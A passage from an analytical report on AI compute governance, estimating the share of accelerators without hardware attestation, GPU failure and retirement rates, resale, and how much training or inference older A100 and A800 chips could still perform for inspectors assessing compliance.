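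That was about 2% of the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI announced in January 2026, and 1.6% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It is about 1% of the estimated 31 million for mid-2026, and at the current growth rate it would be about 0.4% by mid-2027. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use Epoch AI's data in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If that figure is in H100e (the article's unit is just "chips"), the A100s and A800s would account for less than 0.2% of it.

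These percentages are approximate for several reasons, which do not all point the same way:

- **Sales before 2022.** NVIDIA began shipping the A100 in June 2020, so the count misses about a year and a half of sales, as well as the V100s that came before. If the missing chips had as much computing power as all the ones counted, the share in mid-2026 would be about 2%.
- **Other GPUs.** Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards. It also treats sales of the L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU from 2023, as zero, because little information about them is available.
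- **Chips that no longer work.** The count is of cumulative sales. Some of those A100s have failed or gone to scrap, and Epoch AI does not subtract them.
- **Chips that are not yet running.** New GPUs take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If all the A100s and A800s were still running, they would have provided 2.0% or 2.7% of operating computing power, instead of 1.6%.

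These corrections are unlikely to bring the figure near 10%, except perhaps the one for gaming cards, which need a separate count. The share version of the sunset argument works well for NVIDIA's older data-centre GPUs.

Even a small share can be a large absolute amount, however. Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis and has agreed to rent to Anthropic, has about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. The A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in those two years total slightly more, although they are scattered among many owners.

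### Counting Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs

The result changes completely if racks that pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU count as unattested. They should count as unattested unless NVIDIA documents a working attestation chain for them.

According to Epoch AI's table, NVIDIA sold about 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 (1.60 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s). At about 2.53 H100e each, that is 6.4 million H100e, or 20 times the total for the A100s and A800s. Blackwell's share is 35% of the roughly 18.1 million H100e in the quarterly table, and the A100s and A800s bring the combined share to 37%. Using the January total of 15 million would put Blackwell's share at 43%, which is too high because Epoch AI announced "more than" 15 million.

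One uncertainty in the estimate is the number of Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company had shipped 3 million outside China by October 2025, more than Epoch AI estimates from its revenue model. Using his figure would raise the combined share to about 41%.

The larger uncertainty is how many of these GPUs have a Grace CPU as host. Epoch AI calls the NVL72 rack, which uses Grace, "the overwhelmingly popular form factor" for Blackwell, but gives no percentage. If only half of the GPUs had Grace hosts, the combined share would be about 19%. "Overwhelmingly" suggests well over half, so the combined share is probably in the upper part of the range. The conversion to H100e matters much less. Epoch AI rates every Blackwell GPU as if it were in a Grace system, which overstates the speed of GPUs with other hosts by only about 10%.

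More recent data give Blackwell a higher share, about 50% of the world's peak computing power by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's research.

| Chips counted as unattested | Share through October 2025 | Share in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 only | 2% | 1% |
| A100, A800 and half of Blackwell | 19% | 26% |
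| A100, A800 and all of Blackwell | 37% | 51% |

So the A100s' share nearly halved between the two dates while the wider share grew. In mid-2025, Blackwell made up about 27% of the total in Epoch AI's table. For it to reach 50% a year later, while the total grew 2.6×, about 64% of the computing power added that year must have been Blackwell. If most of those GPUs went into Grace racks, then *u* in the dilution formula was far above the existing share, and rapid growth raised the wider share.

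The unattested share should start to fall once NVIDIA's customers switch from Grace Blackwell racks to Vera Rubin. On the optimistic assumption that every chip sold since mid-2026 can attest and does, the share would fall from 51% to about 20% in mid-2027, 8% in mid-2028 and 3% in mid-2029, if total computing power grew 2.5× a year and no older chips were retired. It would reach 1%, the share A100s and A800s have today, in late 2030. If growth fell to 1.3× a year immediately, reaching 1% would take 15 years, or about 11 with 10% annual attrition. The decline will start later than mid-2026, because at the end of July NVIDIA was still selling Blackwell GPUs and had not yet recorded any Rubin revenue.

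Chips from other companies could keep *u* above zero even after that. In the quarterly table, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for 37% of all computing power sold through late 2025. If inspectors could not accept attestation from any of their chips, the unattested share would have been as high as 74%. The remaining 26% consists of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which can attest but may have the feature switched off. The four other companies are also growing quickly. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the previous quarter. Those three months of shipments added about six times the computing power of all the A100s and A800s in the count. So *u* deserves more of an inspector's attention than the old chips do.

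### Why a small world share can hide a large local one

Inspectors usually want to know about a particular developer or country, so they need the growth rate of its own computing power. Growth in one company's data centres does not reduce the share of old chips in another's.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI grew about 17-fold in two years, from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If a developer started with 10% of its computing power unattested, kept all its old chips and added only attested ones, growth at that pace would reduce its unattested share to 0.6% after two years. If it added no chips, the share would still be 10%.

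Export controls can create the same kind of difference between countries. Epoch AI's table lists about 1.1 million H100e of A800s, H800s, H20s and Huawei Ascend chips through 2025. NVIDIA made the first three for China, so if the Ascend chips mostly stayed there too, this is a rough minimum for China's stock. A800s make up about 3.5% of that minimum, compared with about 0.2% of the world total. The true share of older chips in China's stock is harder to estimate, because the table does not show how many ordinary A100s went to China before the US restricted them in late 2022, or how many newer chips arrived by other routes. A government checking whether a rival is complying with a training limit would need these figures, which it can't get from the world total.

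## How and when old accelerators leave service

An accelerator's "lifetime" can mean the time until it breaks, until it costs more to run than it earns, or until its value in its owner's accounts reaches zero, which has no effect on the hardware. Using one word for all three causes much of the confusion about how soon the A100s will leave service.

How fast old accelerators leave service depends on how often they break and how much they cost to run. This rate has little effect on the share of computing power that lacks attestation, but it greatly affects how much computation the old chips can still do.

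### Seven years of GPU failures on Titan

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) applies survival analysis to more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can account for GPUs that were still working when the study ended.

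The data record two kinds of failure. In a double-bit error, two bits flip in the same small block of memory, and the GPU can detect the error but not correct it. In an off-the-bus failure, the host CPU loses its connection to the GPU. Both often led Oak Ridge to replace the GPU.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge first installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had double-bit errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer ("fell off the bus"), so 4,220 (22%) failed. The other 78% had not failed when their records ended. Off-the-bus failures were most common at an age of about 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked near that age and again later, so they may have had two causes.

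Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives about 4% a year. This average is crude because the GPU-years include a newer batch in which few GPUs failed, and because failures in the older batch were clustered in time. The older batch must have failed at a rate much higher than 4% in its worst years.

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the failures bunched together because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the GPUs' circuit boards. These failures began in 2016 and were more common in GPUs that ran hotter or worked harder. *SSH-Net* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, also found that GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage. Titan's record therefore largely reflects one bad component. A100s may not have an equivalent flaw, or they may have a worse one that has yet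 to appear.

Oak Ridge also seems to have removed many more GPUs than failed. Titan held only 18,688 GPUs at once but used more than 30,000 over its lifetime, so Oak Ridge must have removed at least 11,000 before the machine closed, or roughly 10% a year. Ostrouchov and colleagues describe three rounds of rework on the GPUs, so many of the removals were probably preventive, and some of those GPUs may still have worked.

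The evidence from Titan's successor, Summit, is rougher. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, notes that it ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024 and found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second set to replace them. He also mentions an online comment about an academic cluster where less than 20% of the GPUs failed in six years, which would be under 4% a year. That figure is anecdotal but close to the Titan average.

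### Why a stopped training run does not mean a dead GPU

More recent data come mostly from training runs and are easy to misread. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The run was interrupted 466 times. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. That is about 246 GPU-related interruptions in about 2,400 GPU-years, or 10 a year for every 100 GPUs.

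The log records how often the run stopped, so it doesn't establish that 10% of H100s fail permanently each year. Because GPUs in a large run have to stay in step with one another, a fault in one can halt thousands, even if no chip is permanently lost.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures that leave the hardware usable from "fatal" ones, which require a reset, repair or replacement. For example, if part of a GPU's memory develops an error that the GPU cannot correct, the driver blocks off the affected area and the training process crashes. The rest of the memory still works, so the operator can start a new process on the same GPU. A brief network fault can also freeze a run without damaging any GPU.

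The share of failures that a restart can fix varies a lot between clusters. Kim and colleagues cite 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes could resolve 73%. Many of the remaining failures needed only a reset or a repair, or involved another part of the server, so they did not permanently disable a GPU.

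Some further examples show how badly the misreading can go:

- **Meta's OPT-175B.** *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports more than 105 restarts in about two months of training on 992 A100s. If every restart meant a dead GPU, more than a tenth of the cluster would have died in those two months.
- **IBM's AI clusters.** *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. Compounded over a year, that would remove between 22% and 46% of the hardware. But many of the failures called for repair by the vendor, and repaired hardware can go back into service.
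- **Clusters of 100,000 GPUs.** *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes. If each one killed a GPU, about 18% of the cluster would die every year.

Meta has since published more detailed figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is common, that is about 10 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, from all causes. The GPUs' memory, processors and other parts account for 32% of the interruptions, or about three a year per 100 GPUs. Some interruptions caused by connected devices or silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) also involve GPUs, and counting every interruption in those two categories would raise the figure to about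 six.

Even these figures probably overstate the number of bad GPUs, because one faulty machine can stop a run repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data and similar numerical problems to seven servers. But they also credit part of the fall in GPU faults to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation can reduce interruptions while taking more GPUs out of the job, so a low interruption count does not guarantee that few GPUs are leaving. The failure rate also varies with the setting. For clusters of 100,000 GPUs, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the smaller job.

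Estimates based on H100 logs may also overstate how often A100s fail. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s with 40 gigabytes. But the A100s still in service are getting old, and there is no public record of how a large number of them fail in their seventh or eighth year.

It seems reasonable to estimate that 2–5% of A100s break permanently each year. The Titan average falls within this range, as does the narrower count from Meta's newer job, even before excluding GPUs that recovered. A hidden defect could push the rate higher for a few years.

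### When an A100 stops paying for itself

Most chips that leave a data centre still work. Their owner has decided that they are no longer worth running, and the basic rule for that decision is simple. A chip stays on while

rental price × fraction of hours rented > electricity + space + upkeep

The purchase price does not appear because the owner has already paid it and cannot recover it by switching the chip off. An owner who uses the chip in-house can replace the left side with the cost of renting the same computing power elsewhere.

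An A100 draws about 400 watts. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so each A100 accounts for about 800 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 8 cents an hour, or about $700 a year. If space, repairs and staff add another 12 cents an hour, the A100 costs 20 cents an hour to run.

If the chip rents for $1 an hour and has a customer 60% of the time, it brings in an average of 60 cents an hour. Running it costs 20 cents an hour, so the owner makes about $3,500 a year by leaving it on. The rental price would have to fall below 33 cents an hour before switching it off saved money. These prices are illustrative, but the table shows that the result does not depend much on the price of electricity.

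| Electricity price per kWh | Running cost per hour | Rental price at which the A100 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 16 cents | 27 cents |
| 10 cents | 20 cents | 33 cents |
| 20 cents | 28 cents | 47 cents |
| 30 cents | 36 cents | 60 cents |

The table assumes that the chip draws full power even when nobody is renting it, so the true break-even prices are somewhat lower.

New AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If competition from them pushed down the A100's rental price at the same rate, the price would take a little over four years to fall from $1 to 33 cents. If the fall began in 2026, the price would reach 33 cents in late 2030, about ten years after the A100 came out. Strong demand could delay this, and a collapse in demand could bring it forward to next year.

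This assumes that the owner has spare power. If power is short, the owner has to compare the A100s with newer chips that could use the same electricity. Three A100s draw about as much power as one B200 but provide 0.96 H100e, while the B200 provides about 2.5.

If computing power rents at the same price per H100e on both chips, the three A100s bring in $1.80 an hour at 60% occupancy and the B200 about $4.70. A B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Spread over five years, $35,000 comes to 80 cents an hour. The swap adds $2.90 an hour in revenue and costs 80 cents an hour plus the price of a new server, so the owner should replace the A100s even though they are still profitable.

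That only works if the owner can get a B200. In a chip or memory shortage, the A100s stay where they are, and customers who can't find anything newer may bid up their rental price.

Even a swap does not necessarily take the A100s out of use. They were still earning more than they cost to run, so a buyer with cheap, spare electricity could make money with them. A power shortage in Virginia might then move A100s out of the state without reducing the number worldwide.

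### The argument over depreciation

Depreciation is the accounting practice of spreading the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. A company that buys an A100 for $12,000 and expects to use it for six years records an expense of $2,000 a year. If it expects to use it for three years, it records $4,000 a year and reports lower profits at first. In both cases, the chip can keep running after its value on the books reaches zero.

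The large cloud companies lengthened the depreciation periods for their servers before the current boom in AI spending. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its period to 5.5 years for most of its servers, while Amazon shortened its period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of development in AI. These periods apply to servers in general, including many without GPUs.

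In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had disclosed bets against NVIDIA, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation. He argued that NVIDIA's products have a two-to-three-year cycle, so longer depreciation schedules inflate profits, and estimated the understatement at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that is how long GPUs last in practice, and that A100s were still running at high utilisation. The chief executive of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, said that its A100s were fully booked and that, when the contract on a group of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price.

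Both sides have a stake in the answer. NVIDIA wants customers to believe that its GPUs hold their value, and CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy those GPUs. CoreWeave's evidence is more relevant to attrition than Burry's because a chip with a paying customer is still in service, but it comes from one company during a period of very strong demand.

Even if Burry is right about the accounting, that does not support the sunset argument. If A100s lose most of their market value after three years, companies that paid full price for them may have overstated their profits. But the next buyer still gets a working chip at a low price, and the low price does not make it more expensive to run. Fast depreciation is arguably bad for an inspector worried about secret clusters, because it makes them cheaper to assemble.

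### Research use six years after launch

Research papers often name the chips their authors used, which gives another way to see whether old chips are still in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts these mentions. Its publisher belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but the index explains its method, and its figures for old chips don't obviously favor anyone.

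| Chip | Year of launch | Change in mentions, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | −36% |
| V100 | 2017 | −34% |
| A100 | 2020 | +0.4% |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2024 | +111% |

The A100 is projected to have 15,327 mentions in 2026, still more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. So researchers' use of the A100 has stopped growing but has not begun to fall, six years after its launch. Mentions of the nine-year-old V100 and the ten-year-old P100 are dropping by about a third a year.

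If mentions closely tracked the number of working chips, this would suggest that attrition stays low for at least six years and then rises sharply. But they track it only loosely. Air Street Press based the 2026 figures on papers up to 1 June and projected the rest of the year. Papers also appear months after the experiments they describe, so the A100's decline may have started already. And a V100 that no longer appears in papers may still be running a chatbot, or it may be in storage.

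### Built-in obsolescence after three years

Some work on AI governance assumes that chips leave service much faster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that if accelerators last around three years, or if owners upgrade every two, there is "an inbuilt planned obsolescence". The paper argues that this helps security, because attackers have less time to find a way around a chip's protections before it becomes obsolete, and the next generation can fix any weaknesses they found. It cites the Titan study and the Llama 3 report.

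Those sources don't support a three-year physical lifetime. On Titan, off-the-bus failures peaked at about 3.5 years, but 78% of the GPUs in the older batch had no recorded failure, so that peak isn't a typical lifetime. Even if every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 log had destroyed a GPU, losses would be 10% a year, and 73% of the GPUs would still be working after three years.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a shorter estimate of one to three years from an unnamed Google architect. Without a named source or data, this is weak evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with a record like Summit's. Epoch AI says the typical lifespan is probably three to six years, but it uses this estimate only to justify starting its sales count in 2022, for which a rough assumption is enough.

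The alternative premise, an upgrade every two years, is more plausible for the largest developers, who want the newest chips for their biggest runs. It may well limit how long an attacker can exploit a flaw in the chips used for frontier training. But it does little to retire unattested chips, since developers can move their old GPUs to smaller jobs or sell them. This weakens the capability version of the sunset argument, which depends on old chips no longer working, but not the security argument, which depends on them leaving the frontier.

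### How resale takes chips off the record

Suppose a cloud company removes 20,000 of its 100,000 A100s in a year. It scraps 5,000 broken ones and sells the other 15,000 to a dealer. The company's attrition rate is 20%, but the worldwide loss is only 5% of those 100,000 chips, because the ones it sold can still be used elsewhere.

There are buyers for old data-centre GPUs. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article noted that P100s, then several generations old, were selling on eBay for very little. Goedecke observes that graphics cards often still work after years of mining cryptocurrency, although mining puts different demands on a card than AI does. Old servers can also go to universities or smaller cloud companies, or the dealer can split them up and sell the parts.

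A sale can make A100s harder for an inspector to track. While the cloud company owned them, they were in a known building and probably in its accounts. The dealer may keep poor records, and the eventual buyer may keep none. Because A100s cannot attest, a register of them stays up to date only if people report their sales or someone checks in person.

Public records of older accelerators are already sparse. As of July 2026, Air Street Press's index tracked 41,208 A100s in named clusters, about 4% of the roughly one million A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023. The index was never meant to be complete, and most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary cloud data centres whose owners don't publish counts. Still, nobody outside those companies could tell from public data whether the other 96% were running, sold or scrapped.

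A company's report that it has retired its A100s should not count as evidence that they are gone. An inspector would need proof of what happened to each batch, such as a record of verified destruction.

### A range for the attrition rate

A reasonable estimate is that 5% to 15% of A100s will leave service each year until about 2030, with 10% as a working value. The low end covers chips that fail permanently and a few working chips that are scrapped. At the high end, power shortages push many A100s out of large data centres, and some of them find no buyer. Titan's removals, at roughly 10% a year, are in the middle of the range. For V100s and older chips, the drop in research use suggests the rate could be as high as a third a year.

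These are worldwide rates. A single owner can retire everything at once, as Oak Ridge did when it closed Titan. The true rate will also change with age, probably rising once rental prices approach running costs, so a constant rate is only an approximation.

The next table applies several retirement rates to the 1.02 million A100s and A800s from 2022 and 2023, treating them all as new at the start of 2023. The 28% row assumes that chips last three years on average and are equally likely to leave service at any age.

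| Attrition rate | Still in service at the end of 2026 | Still in service at the end of 2030 | Computing power left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 940,000 | 870,000 | 280,000 H100e |
| 5% | 830,000 | 680,000 | 220,000 H100e |
| 10% | 670,000 | 440,000 | 140,000 H100e |
| 15% | 530,000 | 280,000 | 90,000 H100e |
| 28% | 270,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 H100e |

An inspector should choose a row based on how much an error would matter. For a forecast of the world's computing power, 10% is fine, because an error of a few points hardly matters. To put an upper limit on what the old chips could still do, the inspector should assume that few have gone, using 2%, the low end of the breakage estimate, and subtracting more chips only with proof that they were destroyed.

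## What the remaining older data-centre accelerators can still do

An A100 that still works is as fast as it was in 2020. To find out how large a model the surviving A100s could train, an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as for any training run.

NVIDIA gives the A100 a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP (312 trillion FLOP) per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training on this chip. The company also advertises double that speed, but only for models whose weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. If a real run achieves 35% of the lower figure and lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip performs:

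3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

### How many A100s a large run needs

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of A100s it needs. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 800 watts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server.

| Size of run | Example | A100s needed for 100 days | A100s needed for a year | Power for the 100-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
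| 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10,600 | 2,900 | 8 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 21,000 | 5,800 | 17 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold in the revoked US order | 106,000 | 29,000 | 85 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 530,000 | 145,000 | 420 megawatts |

The GPT-4 row is realistic. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts GPT-4's training run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI released the model in March 2023, before NVIDIA had sold many H100s. So OpenAI probably trained it on a cluster of A100s roughly this large.

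Companies rarely want to spend a year on one training run, because competitors could overtake the model before it was finished. A government that wanted one particular ability might be more patient. In a year, it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 2,900 A100s, less than 0.3% of the A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023.

Together, those 1.02 million chips could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If 2% of them leave service each year, the remaining chips could still perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at the end of 2030. Even if 28% leave each year, the 70,000 chips left by then could train three models of GPT-4's size in 100 days.

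### Why nobody could pool them all

These totals are upper limits, and no one could get close to the largest of them, partly because the chips have many owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure covers chips of all ages, so the split for A100s may differ, but anyone who wanted all the A100s would need the cooperation of several large rivals and many smaller owners.

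The chips are also in different countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the United States has received 72% of the world's computing power since 2022, and China about 10%. A single run across both countries would need the two governments to cooperate, and if they did, they would have little to hide from each other.

Chips in different buildings also can't exchange data fast enough for ordinary training. Methods for training over the internet reduce the amount of data exchanged, but they make training somewhat less efficient.

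Finally, breakdowns would often interrupt a very large run. Meta's recent training job on about 32,000 GPUs had around 10 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, a run on 1.02 million GPUs would stop about every five minutes. A run on 21,000 would stop about six times a day, which is tolerable, since Meta's Llama 3 run stopped more than eight times a day.

These obstacles are much smaller for one owner with 20,000 A100s in one data centre. A government could also requisition chips within its own borders. The 121,000 A800s that NVIDIA sold could in theory perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than five times the estimate for GPT-4. If most of them are in China, the Chinese government could try to gather them into a few large sites. It would then need a network to connect them, and the A800's link between GPUs is slower than the A100's. This would be a big project, but far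 more plausible than a worldwide pool.

### How the pool compares with the largest runs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The pool of A100s and A800s could in principle have done almost twice as much. But the largest training runs have grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. If they kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, the pool could do 38% of the computation needed for the largest run in mid-2026, 8% in mid-2027 and 1.5% in mid-2028. That share would fall below 1% in late 2028, or only about four months earlier if 10% of the old chips were retired each year.

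Newer estimates suggest growth has been slower. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about twice the estimate for Grok 4, which was released 14 months earlier. If the 5× trend had held, a run more than six times as large as Grok 4's would have been expected by then.

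OpenAI hasn't published a figure, but the estimate is plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. They were Grace Blackwell GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need a little over four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. (An inspector should currently count these machines as unattested too, so one of the largest runs so far apparently took place on hardware without a full attestation chain.)

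Another company may have trained a somewhat larger model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The post also projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, and the pool's compute would be about 5% of that.

The date at which the pool falls below 1% depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Starting point | Growth of the largest run | Pool falls below 1% |
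|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5× a year | Late 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5× a year | Mid-2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.5× a year | Late 2031 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.8× a year | 2034 |

The 1.8× rate is the pace from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. It rests on only two data points, and OpenAI's next run may be much larger, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. The 2.5× rate matches the growth in computing power of newly sold chips reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the largest run grew 5× a year while chip sales grew 2.5×, that run's share of new chips would double every year, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in run size since 2018 to longer training times and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop increasing.

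A single new data centre can already do more training than the whole pool. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. All the A100s and A800s together could do about 46. An inspector who wants to know who can train the largest models can therefore largely ignore the old chips. But if all of them were still working in late 2028, they could perform roughly as many FLOP as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, though this would be only 1% of the largest run on the 5× trend.

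### What holds old chips back besides speed

Peak speed alone somewhat overstates how well an A100 compares with newer GPUs, which can also read their memory faster, exchange data faster and calculate with numbers stored in fewer bits. The table gives figures for one GPU of each kind, except in the last column.

| GPU | Smallest floating-point format | Memory bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth | GPUs on one NVLink network |
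|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 16-bit | 2.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 8 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 3.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Usually 8 |
| B200 | 4-bit | About 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 8 or 72 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | About 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 72 |

**Memory.** Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. It limits how fast a language model can write, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. A model with 30 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. It fits on one 80-gigabyte A100, which can read all the weights about 34 times a second. In answer to one request, the A100 can therefore write at most about 34 tokens a second, compared with about 370 for a Rubin GPU.

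The A100 can process several requests with each reading of the weights, which raises its total output. But each request needs its own memory, and this model leaves only 20 gigabytes free. Some A100s have only 40 gigabytes and couldn't hold the model in this format.

Memory bandwidth matters outside AI too. Slides from a US supercomputing centre (ALCF, 2021) show an A100 running nine scientific programs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as a V100. That A100 had about 1.7 times the V100's memory bandwidth.

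The differences are largest for long tasks that involve a lot of text. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 GPU has eight times the capacity of an H200 for requests that each start with 262,000 tokens already in memory. A Rubin GPU has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. An A100 would do worse than an H200 because it has less memory and bandwidth. The exact ratios are uncertain, since a GB300 achieved only about half its predicted output when Epoch AI checked the estimate against a real model, Kimi K3.

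**Number formats.** A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. The A100 can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, as NVIDIA notes, but these are hard to use for training. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values than integers of the same size, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones.

An A100's rating of 0.32 H100e is therefore generous, because it is based on integer operations. If a developer can train in 8-bit floating point on an H100 but has to use 16-bit on an A100, the A100 is worth only about 0.16 of an H100. The chip counts above already use the A100's 16-bit speed, so they don't need this correction.

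**Connections between chips.** A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights and the data for updating them. One server can therefore train a model with at most 40 billion weights, and fewer once other memory needs are counted. A larger model has to run across several servers, which exchange data over a network slower than the links inside each server.

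Slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for data, which lowers utilisation. If utilisation fell from 35% to 20%, a GPT-4-scale run would need 37,000 A100s instead of 21,000. That would make the project harder, but 37,000 is still well below the number of A100s that exist.

**Energy.** Based on Epoch AI's power ratings, a GPT-4-scale training run would use about $4 million of electricity on A100s at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $1.5 million on B200s. This difference would matter to a cloud company with thousands of competing customers, but probably not to a government that already had the A100s and wanted to keep a run secret.

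### Work that suits old chips

Most of these limits matter less when chips don't have to work in sync on the same problem. Inference is the simplest example, because one server can hold a moderately large model and answer requests without exchanging data with any other. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* still includes the 80-gigabyte A100 among "current production-grade GPUs". GMI Cloud has a commercial interest because it rents out GPUs, but owners have good reason to keep using old chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight.

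Good measurements of how well A100s do this work are harder to find. The first version of InferenceMAX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covered only the H100 and newer or competing chips.

A limit on training doesn't stop people from using models that already exist, so inference can be a concern for inspectors even if nobody trains a new model. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. They don't say which chips it ran on, and a large model might be slow and expensive to run on A100s.

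A developer can also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another. The speed of any single request hardly matters for this purpose. If the A100 in the earlier example handled 16 requests at once, it would generate about 540 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would generate about 4.7 trillion tokens in 100 days. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. The calculation ignores some delays, and much of the text might be useless, but the developer could filter it. For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right.

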